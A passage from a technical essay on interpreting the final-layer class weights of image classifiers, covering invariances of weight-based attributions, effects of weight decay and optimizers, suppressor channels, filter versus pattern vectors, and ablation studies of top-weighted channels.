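The third change adds a constant $a$ to channel $k$ and subtracts $a\,w_{ck}$ from the bias of each class. This time the weights stay the same, but the contributions change. Adding 1 to channel B raises its activation on the cat image from 1.5 to 2.5, and the biases change from 0 to −1 for cat and from 0 to +1 for dog. B's contribution to cat rises from 1.5 to 2.5, and its class contrast against dog rises from 3 to 5. B's reference average also rises, from 0.6 to 1.6, so its baseline-adjusted contribution is still 0.9.

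An ordinary ResNet usually can't make this change with its own parameters, because the final ReLU sets the lower limit of every channel to zero and the constant has to be added after it. The offset is therefore mostly a choice of zero point. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) describes the same problem for pixels. It compares two networks that classify handwritten digits identically, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The networks have the same gradients but different products of gradient and input. Methods that measure from a reference image give the same result for both networks if the reference shifts with the encoding, as a black image does.

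The table shows which quantities keep their values under each change.

| Quantity | Scale | Shift | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weight, $w_{ck}$ | no | no | yes |
| Contribution, $w_{ck}F_k$ | yes | no | no |
| Baseline-adjusted contribution, $w_{ck}(F_k - \mu_k)$ | yes | no | yes |
| Difference of weights, $w_{ck} - w_{dk}$ | no | yes | yes |
| Class contrast, $(w_{ck} - w_{dk})F_k$ | yes | yes | no |
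| Baseline-adjusted class contrast, $(w_{ck} - w_{dk})(F_k - \mu_k)$ | yes | yes | yes |

Only the last quantity stays the same under all three. For cat against dog on the toy image, it is 0 for A, 1.8 for B and 0.1 for C. These add up to 1.9, which is cat's lead over dog on this image minus its average lead. The lead is the logarithm of $P_c/P_d$, so the predictions alone determine this total.

The order of the classes within one channel also stays the same under all three changes, so channel B favours the same class most in every version of the toy classifier. The common reading is instead used to find which channel matters most to a class, and that can differ between versions.

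### Does training pick a version?

Nobody adds −3 to a column of weights during ordinary training, so perhaps training always ends up with the same version. For the shift this is largely true, and the reason is simple. Networks like these usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. Its gradient on one image is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ck}} = (P_c - y_c)\,F_k,$$

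where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Both the probabilities and the $y_c$ add up to one over the classes, so the gradients add up to zero. On the toy cat image, the gradients for channel B are −0.156 for cat, 0.082 for dog and 0.074 for car. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights a batch at a time in proportion to these gradients, therefore never changes a channel's average weight over the classes, $\bar w_k$.

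Weight decay does change it. This common addition to training shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the average after $n$ steps is

$$\bar w_k(n) = (1 - \eta\lambda)^n\,\bar w_k(0).$$

The gradients maintain the differences between the classes' weights but not their average, so the average shrinks towards zero. Kunin and colleagues tested this prediction on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet. The sums of the final layer's weights over the classes followed the predicted exponential curves almost exactly. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives a compatible result for a simplified model with weight decay, where every solution with the lowest possible loss is a symmetric arrangement whose class weights add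 up to zero.

How much the average shrinks depends on the training settings. Kunin and colleagues trained for 100 passes with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256, or about 39,000 steps. At a decay strength of 0.005, virtually none of the initial average would be left. At 0.0001, about two thirds would remain without momentum, but only about 2% with a typical momentum setting of 0.9, which multiplies each gradient's total effect by about ten. The initial average is usually small anyway. If the starting weights are independent, random and centred on zero, their average over 1,000 classes is typically about 3% of the size of a single weight, although over ten classes it is about 32%.

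Once the average is zero, a positive weight means that the channel raises this class's logit by more than it raises the average class's. If the biases also average to zero, so do the logits. Each logit then equals the log of its class's probability minus the average log probability over all classes, so the predictions determine the logits.

This partly answers a question Srinivas and Fleuret raise: why do logit gradients look so sensible in practice if they can be arbitrary? Their answer is that the logits implicitly model which images are typical of each class. They tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 by adding a penalty that brings the implicit model closer to the data. The gradients became better at finding pixels the network could do without, though accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible. That seems too strict to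 me for the final layer of a network trained with weight decay, because training has already removed most of the arbitrary part.

A more recent reply to the problem gives indirect support for this. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, explain the gap between a class's logit and the average of its rivals' logits. In a network with $C$ classes that ends in pooling and one linear layer, this replaces the class weight with

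$$w_{ck} - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq c} w_{jk} = \frac{C}{C-1}\,(w_{ck} - \bar w_k).$$

If the average weight is already zero, the new heatmap is the old one times a constant. Piland and colleagues compared the two heatmaps on four ordinary ImageNet networks and 5,000 images and found them almost identical, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they instead subtracted the logit of the strongest competing class, the difference on a ResNet was 0.086. An average weight near zero would produce this pattern, but they did not check the weights.

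They also fine-tuned the networks to give misleading heatmaps while keeping their accuracy. In the ResNet, the ordinary heatmaps then changed by 0.232 on average, and those based on the contrast with the average rival changed by 0.057. Two of the other networks showed the same pattern, but in the fourth, ConvNeXt, both kinds of heatmap changed by about the same amount (0.115 against 0.111). So the ordinary weights may be a fair guide to channel relevance in an honestly trained network but a poor one after someone has tampered with it.

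### What training leaves open

The argument about averages depends on the optimizer. Adam, an alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so the steps for different classes no longer cancel. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) trained a linear softmax classifier with 512 classes using twelve optimizers. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, kept the average weights constant up to rounding error, while Adam and five others changed them substantially.

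Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, found a large drift in language models, whose classes are the possible next word pieces. With Adam, the length of the average weight vector was 63% to 82% of the average length of the individual vectors, compared with at most 3% with a variant that uses one divisor for all classes. Word frequencies are far more uneven than the class sizes in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so the drift in image classifiers may well be smaller, but it is not guaranteed to be negligible. Without weight decay, any average present at the start or added by drift stays in the weights.

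Training does less to determine the scale of the weights. Kunin and colleagues show that strong weight decay tends to equalise the squared sizes of the weights going into and out of a ReLU unit. This favours a particular scale for each channel but does not make channels comparable. Two channels with equally large incoming and outgoing weights can still vary by very different amounts from image to image, because the variation also depends on how often and how strongly their patterns occur. In a ResNet, batch normalisation and shortcuts complicate the balance further. Even with perfectly centred weights, a ranking of channels by weight may largely reflect differences in the channels' scales.

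### Repairing the weights

Centring removes the shift by subtracting the channel's average weight over all classes from each of its weights. This requires no images. It also leaves the predictions unchanged, as *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) proves for language models. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) centres the weights during training.

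Standardising removes the scale and the offset. Subtract from each pooled activation its average $\mu_k$ over a reference set and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$, then multiply the weights by $\sigma_k$ and let the biases absorb the rest. Together with centring, this gives

$$\tilde w_{ck} = \sigma_k\,(w_{ck} - \bar w_k).$$

The new weight measures how much the logit of $c$ rises, relative to the average class, when channel $k$ rises by one standard deviation. Computing it requires running the reference images through the network, which gives up the main convenience of reading weights from a file. The variances stored in the batch normalisation layers cannot be used instead, because they describe responses at single positions before the shortcut is added and before pooling.

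For the toy classifier, suppose the standard deviations are 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C.

| | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight for cat | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Centred | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Centred and standardised | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.05 |
| Cat minus dog, standardised | 0 | 1.6 | −0.1 |

A's weight starts at twice B's and ends at a quarter of B's. The last two rows are exactly the same for the versions of the classifier with A multiplied by ten or shifted by −3.

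The last row is included because centring compares cat with the average class, which may not be the comparison that matters. A's centred weight for cat is positive only because A separates cats and dogs from cars. With 1,000 classes, most of the average comes from classes that nobody would confuse with a cat. Comparing pairs of classes avoids this problem, but 1,000 classes make 499,500 pairs, so in practice one has to choose a class to compare against, such as the one with the second-highest logit.

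## Correlated channels and misleading weights

Centring and standardising adjust each channel separately, but a class weight also depends on the other channels. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain this for models that predict what a person is looking at from brain recordings. The weight of one measurement reflects what it adds to the rest of the model, which can differ greatly from how well it predicts on its own. When channels are correlated, a channel with no information about a class can get a large weight, and an informative channel can get a weight of zero.

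### A channel that cancels noise

Suppose channel 1 responds to cat fur and glare, while channel 2 responds only to glare. Let $z$ be 1 if the image shows a cat and 0 if not, and let $q$ be 1 if there is glare and 0 if not. Then $F_1 = z + q$ and $F_2 = q$. The table covers four equally common kinds of image.

| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 minus channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, no glare | 1 | 0 | 1 |
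| Cat, glare | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No cat, no glare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No cat, glare | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Channel 1 alone can't separate the classes, because it has the same value for a cat without glare as for glare without a cat. Channel 2 alone is no better than guessing. But channel 1 minus channel 2 is exactly $z$, so the best weights for cat are (1, −1). According to the common reading, channel 2 counts against cat as strongly as channel 1 counts for it, even though glare is equally common with and without cats. Channel 2 is a suppressor channel, meaning that it carries no information about the class and gets its weight by cancelling noise in another channel.

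The two-channel example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), where the channels are sensors on the head and the noise could be a heartbeat. For image classifiers, *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists lighting, weather and objects that block the view as possible suppressors.

The repairs from the previous section don't solve this problem. Standardising changes the weights to about (0.71, −0.5), so channel 2 still looks negatively relevant. The baseline-adjusted class contrast does worse on some images. Suppose the readout is the "cat" score minus the "no cat" score. On an image of a cat without glare, channel 1 equals its average of 1 and gets no credit, while channel 2 is 0.5 below its average and gets all the credit, +0.5.

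A suppressor can also have a positive weight that is larger than the informative channel's. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have different averages in channel 1 (1.5 and −1.5) and the same average in channel 2, but the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, even though channel 2 carries no class information. In their sample, the correlation with the class was 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone, and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

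How large the misleading weight gets depends on the noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best weights for two channels whose noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, where only channel 1 carries the class:

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor gets no weight when the noise is uncorrelated. When the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the noise correlation is 0.8, its weight is about as large as the informative channel's but has the opposite sign.

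These weights describe the model correctly. Raising channel 2 by one without changing channel 1 would lower the cat score by exactly one. But it would be a mistake to conclude that glare is evidence against a cat. Haufe and colleagues illustrate this with two users of brain recordings. An engineer building a brain-computer interface needs the weights because they extract the signal most accurately. A surgeon needs to know which tissue produces the signal, and one who relied on the weights could cut in the wrong place.

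### Filter and pattern

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, because it extracts a signal from the channels and removes noise. They identify which channels contain the signal by computing a second vector, the pattern, which describes how each channel varies with the signal.

Its derivation starts from the readout $s = w^\top F$, where $F$ is the list of pooled activations. The readout can be a logit, but a difference between two logits is safer because shifting the weights of all classes together doesn't affect it. Now reverse the direction and describe the channels in terms of the readout:

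$$F - \mu = a\,(s - \mu_s) + r$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu_s$ are averages, $a$ is the pattern, and $r$ is whatever remains. If $r$ is uncorrelated with $s$, so that the pattern accounts for everything in the channels that varies linearly with the readout, then taking the covariance of both sides with $s$ gives $\mathrm{Cov}(F, s) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$. Because $s$ is a weighted sum of the channels, $\mathrm{Cov}(F, s)$ is also $\mathrm{Cov}(F)\,w$. The pattern is therefore

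$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F)\,w}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

Each entry $a_k$ is the slope one would get by regressing channel $k$ on the readout, or how much the channel rises on average when the readout rises by one. For the glare example,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F)\,w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of the readout is 0.25, so the pattern is (1, 0), and channel 2 drops out.

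Filter and pattern point in the same direction exactly when $w$ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, meaning that multiplying $w$ by the matrix only stretches it. This holds for every possible $w$ only if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Haufe and colleagues mention only the lack of correlation, but with unequal variances each weight is multiplied by its own channel's variance, so filter and pattern have the same signs but may rank the channels differently. Standardised channels have equal variances, so only correlation can make the directions differ. Even when channels are correlated, a particular $w$ can be an eigenvector. For two channels with equal variances, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are eigenvectors whatever the correlation.

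Another formula computes patterns for several readouts at once: $A = \mathrm{Cov}(F)\,W\,\mathrm{Cov}(S)^{-1}$, where $S$ is the list of readouts and the columns of $W$ are their filters. It works only if no readout is a weighted sum of the others. An ImageNet ResNet-18 can't meet this condition because it computes 1,000 logits from 512 channels. Even where the formula works, each pattern depends on which other readouts are included, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that weights from readouts to channels are hard to interpret for the same reason as filter weights. For a classifier, it is simpler to compute a pattern for one logit or one pair of classes at a time.

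Haufe and colleagues tested both vectors on simulated 64-channel data consisting of 10% signal, 60% structured noise from a single source and 30% other noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, trained logistic regression on them, and compared the results with the signal's true pattern. The weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty (on the sum of the weights' absolute values) and 0.76 with an L2 penalty (on the sum of their squares). The computed patterns correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99. In a corner of the grid that contained structured noise but no signal, all the filters had large, mostly negative weights, which recurred across datasets and so would have passed a test of statistical significance.

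The simulation suits the method because its data really are a weighted sum of signal and noise. On real data, a poor readout gives a poor pattern, because any noise left in the readout makes the noisy channels show up in the pattern. A pattern also shows which channels are associated with a class, whether or not the classifier uses them, so it can't replace the weights as a description of what the classifier computes. For example, if cats often lie on sofas, a sofa channel will have a positive entry in the pattern for cat even if its class weight is zero.

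### Duplicate channels

Correlation causes a different problem when two channels carry the same information. Suppose $F_1$ and $F_2$ are equal on every image. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1) then all give a score of $2F_1$, so no test on these images can distinguish the three classifiers. Yet judging by its weight, channel 2 looks positively relevant in the first, irrelevant in the second and negatively relevant in the third.

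| Weights | Score when both channels are 1 | L2 penalty | L1 penalty | Score when only channel 2 rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

An L2 penalty is smallest for the even split, (1, 1). An L1 penalty is the same for (1, 1), (2, 0) and every other split without a negative weight, but larger for (3, −1). Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that LASSO, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, may pick one of two such measurements arbitrarily. Small differences in scale can determine which one it picks. If channel 2 were always 1% larger than channel 1, the L1 penalty would be smallest with all the weight on channel 2, since a slightly smaller weight would then give the same score.

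Without a penalty, the split depends on the initial weights. If the features are fixed, the gradient of a class weight is proportional to its channel's activation, so two identical channels get identical updates and the difference between their weights never changes. Weight decay, which acts as an L2 penalty under plain gradient descent, shrinks this difference towards zero. Training with weight decay should therefore bring the weights of identical, fixed channels close to the even split, but real channels are rarely exact duplicates, and their filters keep changing during training.

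The split between the weights still matters because, as the last column of the table shows, raising channel 2 alone increases the score with weights (1, 1), leaves it unchanged with (2, 0) and lowers it with (3, −1). If an attacker could move each channel by up to $\delta$, the score could change by up to $2\delta$ with (1, 1) or (2, 0), but by up to $4\delta$ with (3, −1). The pattern is (0.5, 0.5) for all three classifiers, because it depends only on how the channels vary in the data. So the weights contain information about unusual inputs that the pattern lacks.

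### Filters and patterns in deep networks

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, extended this analysis to deep networks, where every neuron is a small linear readout of the layer before it. They begin with the same two-channel example and observe that the noise largely determines the direction of the weights. If glare raised channel 2 by only half as much as channel 1, the weights would have to change from (1, −1) to (1, −2), even though nothing about cats had changed. Unstructured noise is less of a problem because no choice of weights can cancel it, so the smallest weights that recover the signal point along the pattern.

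To find out which kind of noise matters in practice, they examined a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they estimated the part of the input that varies with its output, subtracted it, and measured how well the best linear combination of the remainder could still predict the output. A good estimate leaves a remainder that predicts the output poorly. Estimates based on the weights removed some of the information about the output in the first layer, but in higher layers they were not much better than random directions. Estimates based on patterns removed far more throughout the network.

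This is good evidence that filters and patterns differ inside a trained network, but weaker evidence that patterns explain the network better. The formula for the pattern is derived by requiring the remainder to be uncorrelated with the output, which is almost what the test measures. In a more independent test, Kindermans and colleagues covered image patches in the order each method ranked them and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. The simple linear pattern did worse than the weights. A modified version, with separate patterns for a neuron's positive and negative outputs, did best by a large margin. They made this change because a ReLU discards negative outputs, so the weights only need to cancel the noise that occurs when the output is positive. Class logits have no ReLU after them, so the simple formula is right at least for the final layer.

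PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the pattern, $w_k a_k$. For a linear readout, these products add up to one, and each is the share of the readout's variance that comes from that channel's contribution. In the suppressor example, the products are 1 and 0. For duplicate channels with weights (3, −1), however, they are 1.5 and −0.5, so they still depend on how the weight is arbitrarily split between the duplicates.

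The same distinction affects methods that look for a concept, such as stripes or a water background, as a direction across many channels. The usual approach trains a linear classifier to detect the concept and uses its weights as the direction, so the direction is a filter. In *Navigating neural space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) propose directions based on the pattern instead. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) cite that paper in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* and explain when the choice matters. For a concept present in half of the images, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the average activations with and without it. The best filter is that difference multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix.

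Fel and colleagues compared the two in an experiment on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. In their version, all 2,066 training images showed landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so a classifier could succeed by looking only at the background. They trained classifiers on fixed features from DINOv2, a large vision network, with a penalty for depending on a chosen background direction. They chose the unit direction $v$ that maximises

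$$R^2(v)\,V(v)^\gamma,$$

where $R^2(v)$ is the squared correlation between the background and the activation along $v$, and $V(v)$ is the variance of that activation. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the filter and $\gamma = 1$ the pattern, while very large values give the direction of greatest variance.

With the filter, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as the direction moved towards the pattern and levelled off for $\gamma$ between 1 and 2. Part of the reason is that when the background changes by $\delta$, the activations move by $\delta$ times the pattern $v$, so a linear score with weights $w$ changes by $\delta\,w^\top v$. This change is zero if $w$ is perpendicular to the pattern, but generally not if $w$ is perpendicular to the filter. The images used to estimate the directions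 showed every bird on both backgrounds, a clean comparison that few datasets offer.

### Do suppressors deserve importance?

Whether an explanation should give a suppressor any importance depends partly on what "importance" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target, and notes that people often draw conclusions about the relation from the influence. Wilming, Haufe and colleagues tentatively adopt the statistical definition as their standard, so a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the class.

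By that standard, most of the methods they analysed fail. The gradient gives the suppressor a nonzero value, and so do tests that remove a channel or shuffle its values between images. Only some methods, such as the pattern, give it zero. The observational Shapley value, which accounts for correlations between channels, doesn't solve the problem either. On the image of a cat without glare, it gives each channel 0.25. Knowing only one channel doesn't change the expected score on this image. The score rises when both are known, and the Shapley value divides that rise equally between them.

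The obvious reply is that the suppressor should count as important, because removing channel 2 makes the classifier worse. That is why removal and shuffling detect it, and an explanation that left it out would hide something the model needs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives a medical example that supports both views. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and that normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would then use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who saw a negative weight for age might wrongly conclude that old age protects against the disease, but one who was told that age had no importance might leave it out of the form, which would make the predictions worse.

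Distinguishing a channel from the thing it detects resolves much of the disagreement. In the glare example, fur raises channel 1 only, so its pattern is (1, 0) and its effect on the score is 1. Glare raises both channels equally, so its pattern is (1, 1) and its effect is 1 − 1 = 0. The classifier needs channel 2 to cancel the effect of glare on channel 1. Channel 2 is therefore important to the computation, even though glare doesn't count against "cat".

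The account of the computation is the one that matters for robustness. Glare moves the two channels together on ordinary images, but an adversarial change need not. If an attacker could raise channel 2 by one without affecting channel 1, the score for an image of a cat would fall from 1 to 0, the same as for an image with no cat. An explanation that gave channel 2 no importance would omit this weakness.

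## Whether the highest-weighted channels carry the decision

The most direct way to test whether a classifier depends on a channel is ablation, which means removing the channel, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and seeing what changes. In the final layer, each logit is a sum, so setting channels to zero lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their contributions, and setting them to their averages lowers it by the sum of their baseline-adjusted contributions. Anyone who has stored an image's pooled activations can therefore calculate how any removal would affect the logits without running the network again.

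Most experiments measure accuracy, however, and accuracy does not add up in this way.

### From scores to predictions

A prediction depends on which logit is highest. Removing a set $R$ of channels lets a rival class $d$ overtake class $c$ only if the channels' class contrasts add up to more than the lead of $c$:

$$\sum_{k \in R} (w_{ck} - w_{dk})F_k > S_c - S_d$$

The toy classifier shows that whether a channel carries the decision depends little on the size of its weights. The table gives the classifier's logits for the cat image with each channel set to zero in turn.

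| Removed channel | Cat | Dog | Car | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 | cat |
| A | 1.4 | −1.4 | 0 | cat |
| B | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 | dog |
| C | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | cat |

Channel A has the largest weight for cat, but the classifier still predicts cat without it. Removing channel B, which has half that weight, changes the prediction to dog.

The number of small contributions matters too. Suppose a layer has 512 channels, each with an activation of 1. Ten have a class contrast of 0.5 for cat against dog, and the other 502 have a contrast of 0.01. The ten large ones add 5 to cat's lead and the small ones add 5.02. Removing either group still leaves cat ahead, so the top ten channels are sufficient for the decision but not necessary.

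In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Removing two units together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. The network has two hidden layers with ReLUs, so nonlinearity may explain part of the extra loss and redundancy the rest.

### Keeping ten weights per class

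Testing whether the highest-weighted channels carry the decision requires measuring how well the classifier does with only those channels and how well it does without them. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) made both measurements in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They wanted to know whether a person looking for faults in a network needs to examine only its most prominent features, much as credit companies explain a decision by its principal reasons.

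Their main proposal was to leave the channels of a trained network as they are and fit a new final layer that uses only a few of them. They did this with an elastic net, which adds a penalty to the prediction loss:

$$\lambda\left(\alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ the balance between its L1 and L2 parts. The L1 part sets many weights to exactly zero, and the L2 part makes strongly correlated channels enter the model together. The fitting starts with a penalty so strong that only the biases are nonzero, then weakens it over a series of 100 values, starting each fit from the previous solution. For ImageNet, with 2,048 channels and over a million images, the whole series took about six hours. Among the fitted layers, Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out images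 was within 5% of the best. They report that about 20 channels per class are enough for an accurate ImageNet classifier.

*Improving Deep Network Debuggability via Sparse Decision Layers* (Wong and Santurkar, 2021) standardises every pooled activation before fitting, so the weights of different channels share a common scale. The penalty also removes the freedom to shift a channel's weights for all classes together. The dense layer in the paper's comparison appears to have the same advantages, because in the accompanying code the weights labelled "dense" are the last and least penalised in the series, not the ones the network originally learned. If it does, deleting one of its weights fixes the channel at its average value for that class's logit, which is milder than setting the channel to zero when the channel is always on.

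In the test, Wong and colleagues first kept only the $k$ weights of largest magnitude, positive or negative, and then kept only the others. On ImageNet, $k$ was 10. They don't say that this means ten channels for each class, but it almost certainly does, because ten channels in total could hardly distinguish 1,000 classes as well as the sparse layers did. The table gives the percentage of test images that each version classified correctly.

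| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | All weights | Top 10 | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained, dense | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 |
| Normally trained, sparse | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| Adversarially trained, dense | 61.23 | 28.99 | 34.65 |
| Adversarially trained, sparse | 59.99 | 45.82 | 19.83 |

The largest weights matter. In the normally trained network with a dense layer, the ten largest weights per class are 0.5% of the total, yet keeping only these retains 79% of the accuracy, and deleting them lowers accuracy by almost 19 percentage points. But the other 2,038 weights do nearly as well on their own as the top ten. Someone who inspected only the top ten channels for each class would overlook channels that can classify more than half of all images without them. The remaining channels probably do this well partly because many of them are correlated with the top ten and carry much of the same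 information.

How much the decision depends on the largest weights varies a great deal between tasks. On Places-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene, a normally trained network with a dense layer scored 83.30% with all its weights, 83.60% with the top ten and 81.20% with the rest, so either group was enough on its own. When BERT, a language model, classified sentences as positive or negative, it scored 53.10% with the five largest weights, hardly better than guessing, but 91.28% with the rest and 91.51% with all of them.

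Choosing the top ten separately for each class also deletes individual weights, so a channel can stay in the score for cat but disappear from the score for dog. In the toy classifier, channel A has the largest weight in magnitude for all three classes. If each class keeps only that weight, cat and dog tie at 1.0 on the cat image. If each class keeps only the other two weights, cat wins with 1.4, against 0 for car and −1.4 for dog. Channel A can't separate cat from dog because the two classes share it. This could easily happen in ImageNet, which has many similar classes.

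Ranking channels by weight, even standardised weight, also ignores how strongly each channel responds to the class. Repeating the test with the ten channels that have the largest average contributions would show how much of the missing accuracy comes from the ranking and how much from the number of channels.

### Comparing the two kinds of training

The top ten weights retained 79% of the normally trained network's accuracy but only 47% of the adversarially trained network's. Adversarial training may therefore spread each decision over more channels. The sparse layers give this some support. Without its ten largest weights, the layer fitted to the adversarially trained network reached 19.83% accuracy, compared with 10.84% for the layer fitted to the normally trained network. The difference was larger on Places-10, where the accuracies were 40.20% and 10.00% respectively, the second of which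 is chance.

The dense layers fit this account less well. Deleting the top ten weights lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 26.6 percentage points, compared with 18.8 for the normally trained network. The drop should have been smaller if the adversarially trained network depended less on those weights. Smaller leads for the correct class would explain both results, since a network with small leads will make more mistakes after losing either group of weights. Small leads would be unsurprising in a network that already gets 39% of the images wrong. The published accuracies can't separate the two explanations, but the distribution of leads in each network could.

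The comparison also involves only one ResNet-50 of each kind, and differences in architecture can have large effects too. Wong and colleagues also tested a wider, normally trained ImageNet network. Its dense layer scored 77.07% with all weights, 72.42% with only the top ten and 48.75% with the rest. Its top-ten score is 14 points higher than the normally trained ResNet-50's, about half the gap between the two ResNet-50s. Deleting the top ten lowered the wide network's accuracy by 28.3 points, a larger drop than in the adversarially trained network.

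The attack used in training matters too. Wong and colleagues limited the total change to each image to a Euclidean distance of at most 3 and ran three attack steps per image, whereas the bounds of 8/255 and 4/255 discussed earlier limit the change to each colour value separately. All the accuracies are for unaltered images, so they can't be used to tell which channels an adversarially trained network relies on to classify attacked images correctly.

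### Removing one channel at a time

Other researchers have removed single channels, and their results led to a dispute about whether channels that respond to one class matter at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective a channel is with the index

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

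where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all other classes. A channel that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then set units or channels to zero one at a time and recorded the effect on the test loss, in networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

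Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. Its rank correlation with the damage from removing a channel was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, so removing more selective channels there tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggested that selective channels might even be harmful, and that focusing on them when studying networks could be misleading.

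Zhou, who also led the class activation mapping paper, replied with Sun and colleagues in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They repeated the experiment but recorded accuracy on each class separately, using AlexNet and ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One channel in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percentage points.

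These results are compatible with the earlier ones. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can offset that. For more than half of the channels in this layer, removing the channel reduces accuracy by more than 10 points in at least one class. Removing selective channels reduced overall accuracy less than removing unselective ones, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it reduced accuracy more in the worst-affected class.

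The worst-affected of 365 classes will look bad partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues compared removing a single channel with removing a random direction that mixes many channels. To remove a direction, they rotated the layer's activations at random, removed one of the resulting directions and rotated the rest back. This did less harm to the worst-affected class than removing a single channel did, which is good evidence that individual channels specialise.

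They also removed channels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal hurt a chosen class most. Removing the first five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random channels made almost no difference. The size of the loss shows that a class can depend heavily on a few channels, although this method was bound to beat random choice because it selects channels by the damage their removal causes.

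None of this tests the class weights directly. In AlexNet, three fully connected layers separate the last convolutional layer from the logits, so its channels have no single weight for each class. The study instead related the damage to each channel's selectivity, its correlation with the class probability, its match with labelled concepts and the size of its filter weights. In a ResNet, one could compare the class weights with the class-level losses using only the stored pooled activations.

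A fair comparison between normally and adversarially trained networks should use the same batch normalisation and dropout settings for both. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, the worst class-level losses became smaller, while accuracy stayed about the same. Randomly dropping half of the last convolutional layer's channels during training reduced these losses much further but lowered accuracy by 2%.

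The method of removal also matters. In CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because a channel that responds to few images is usually at zero, so it seldom takes its average value.

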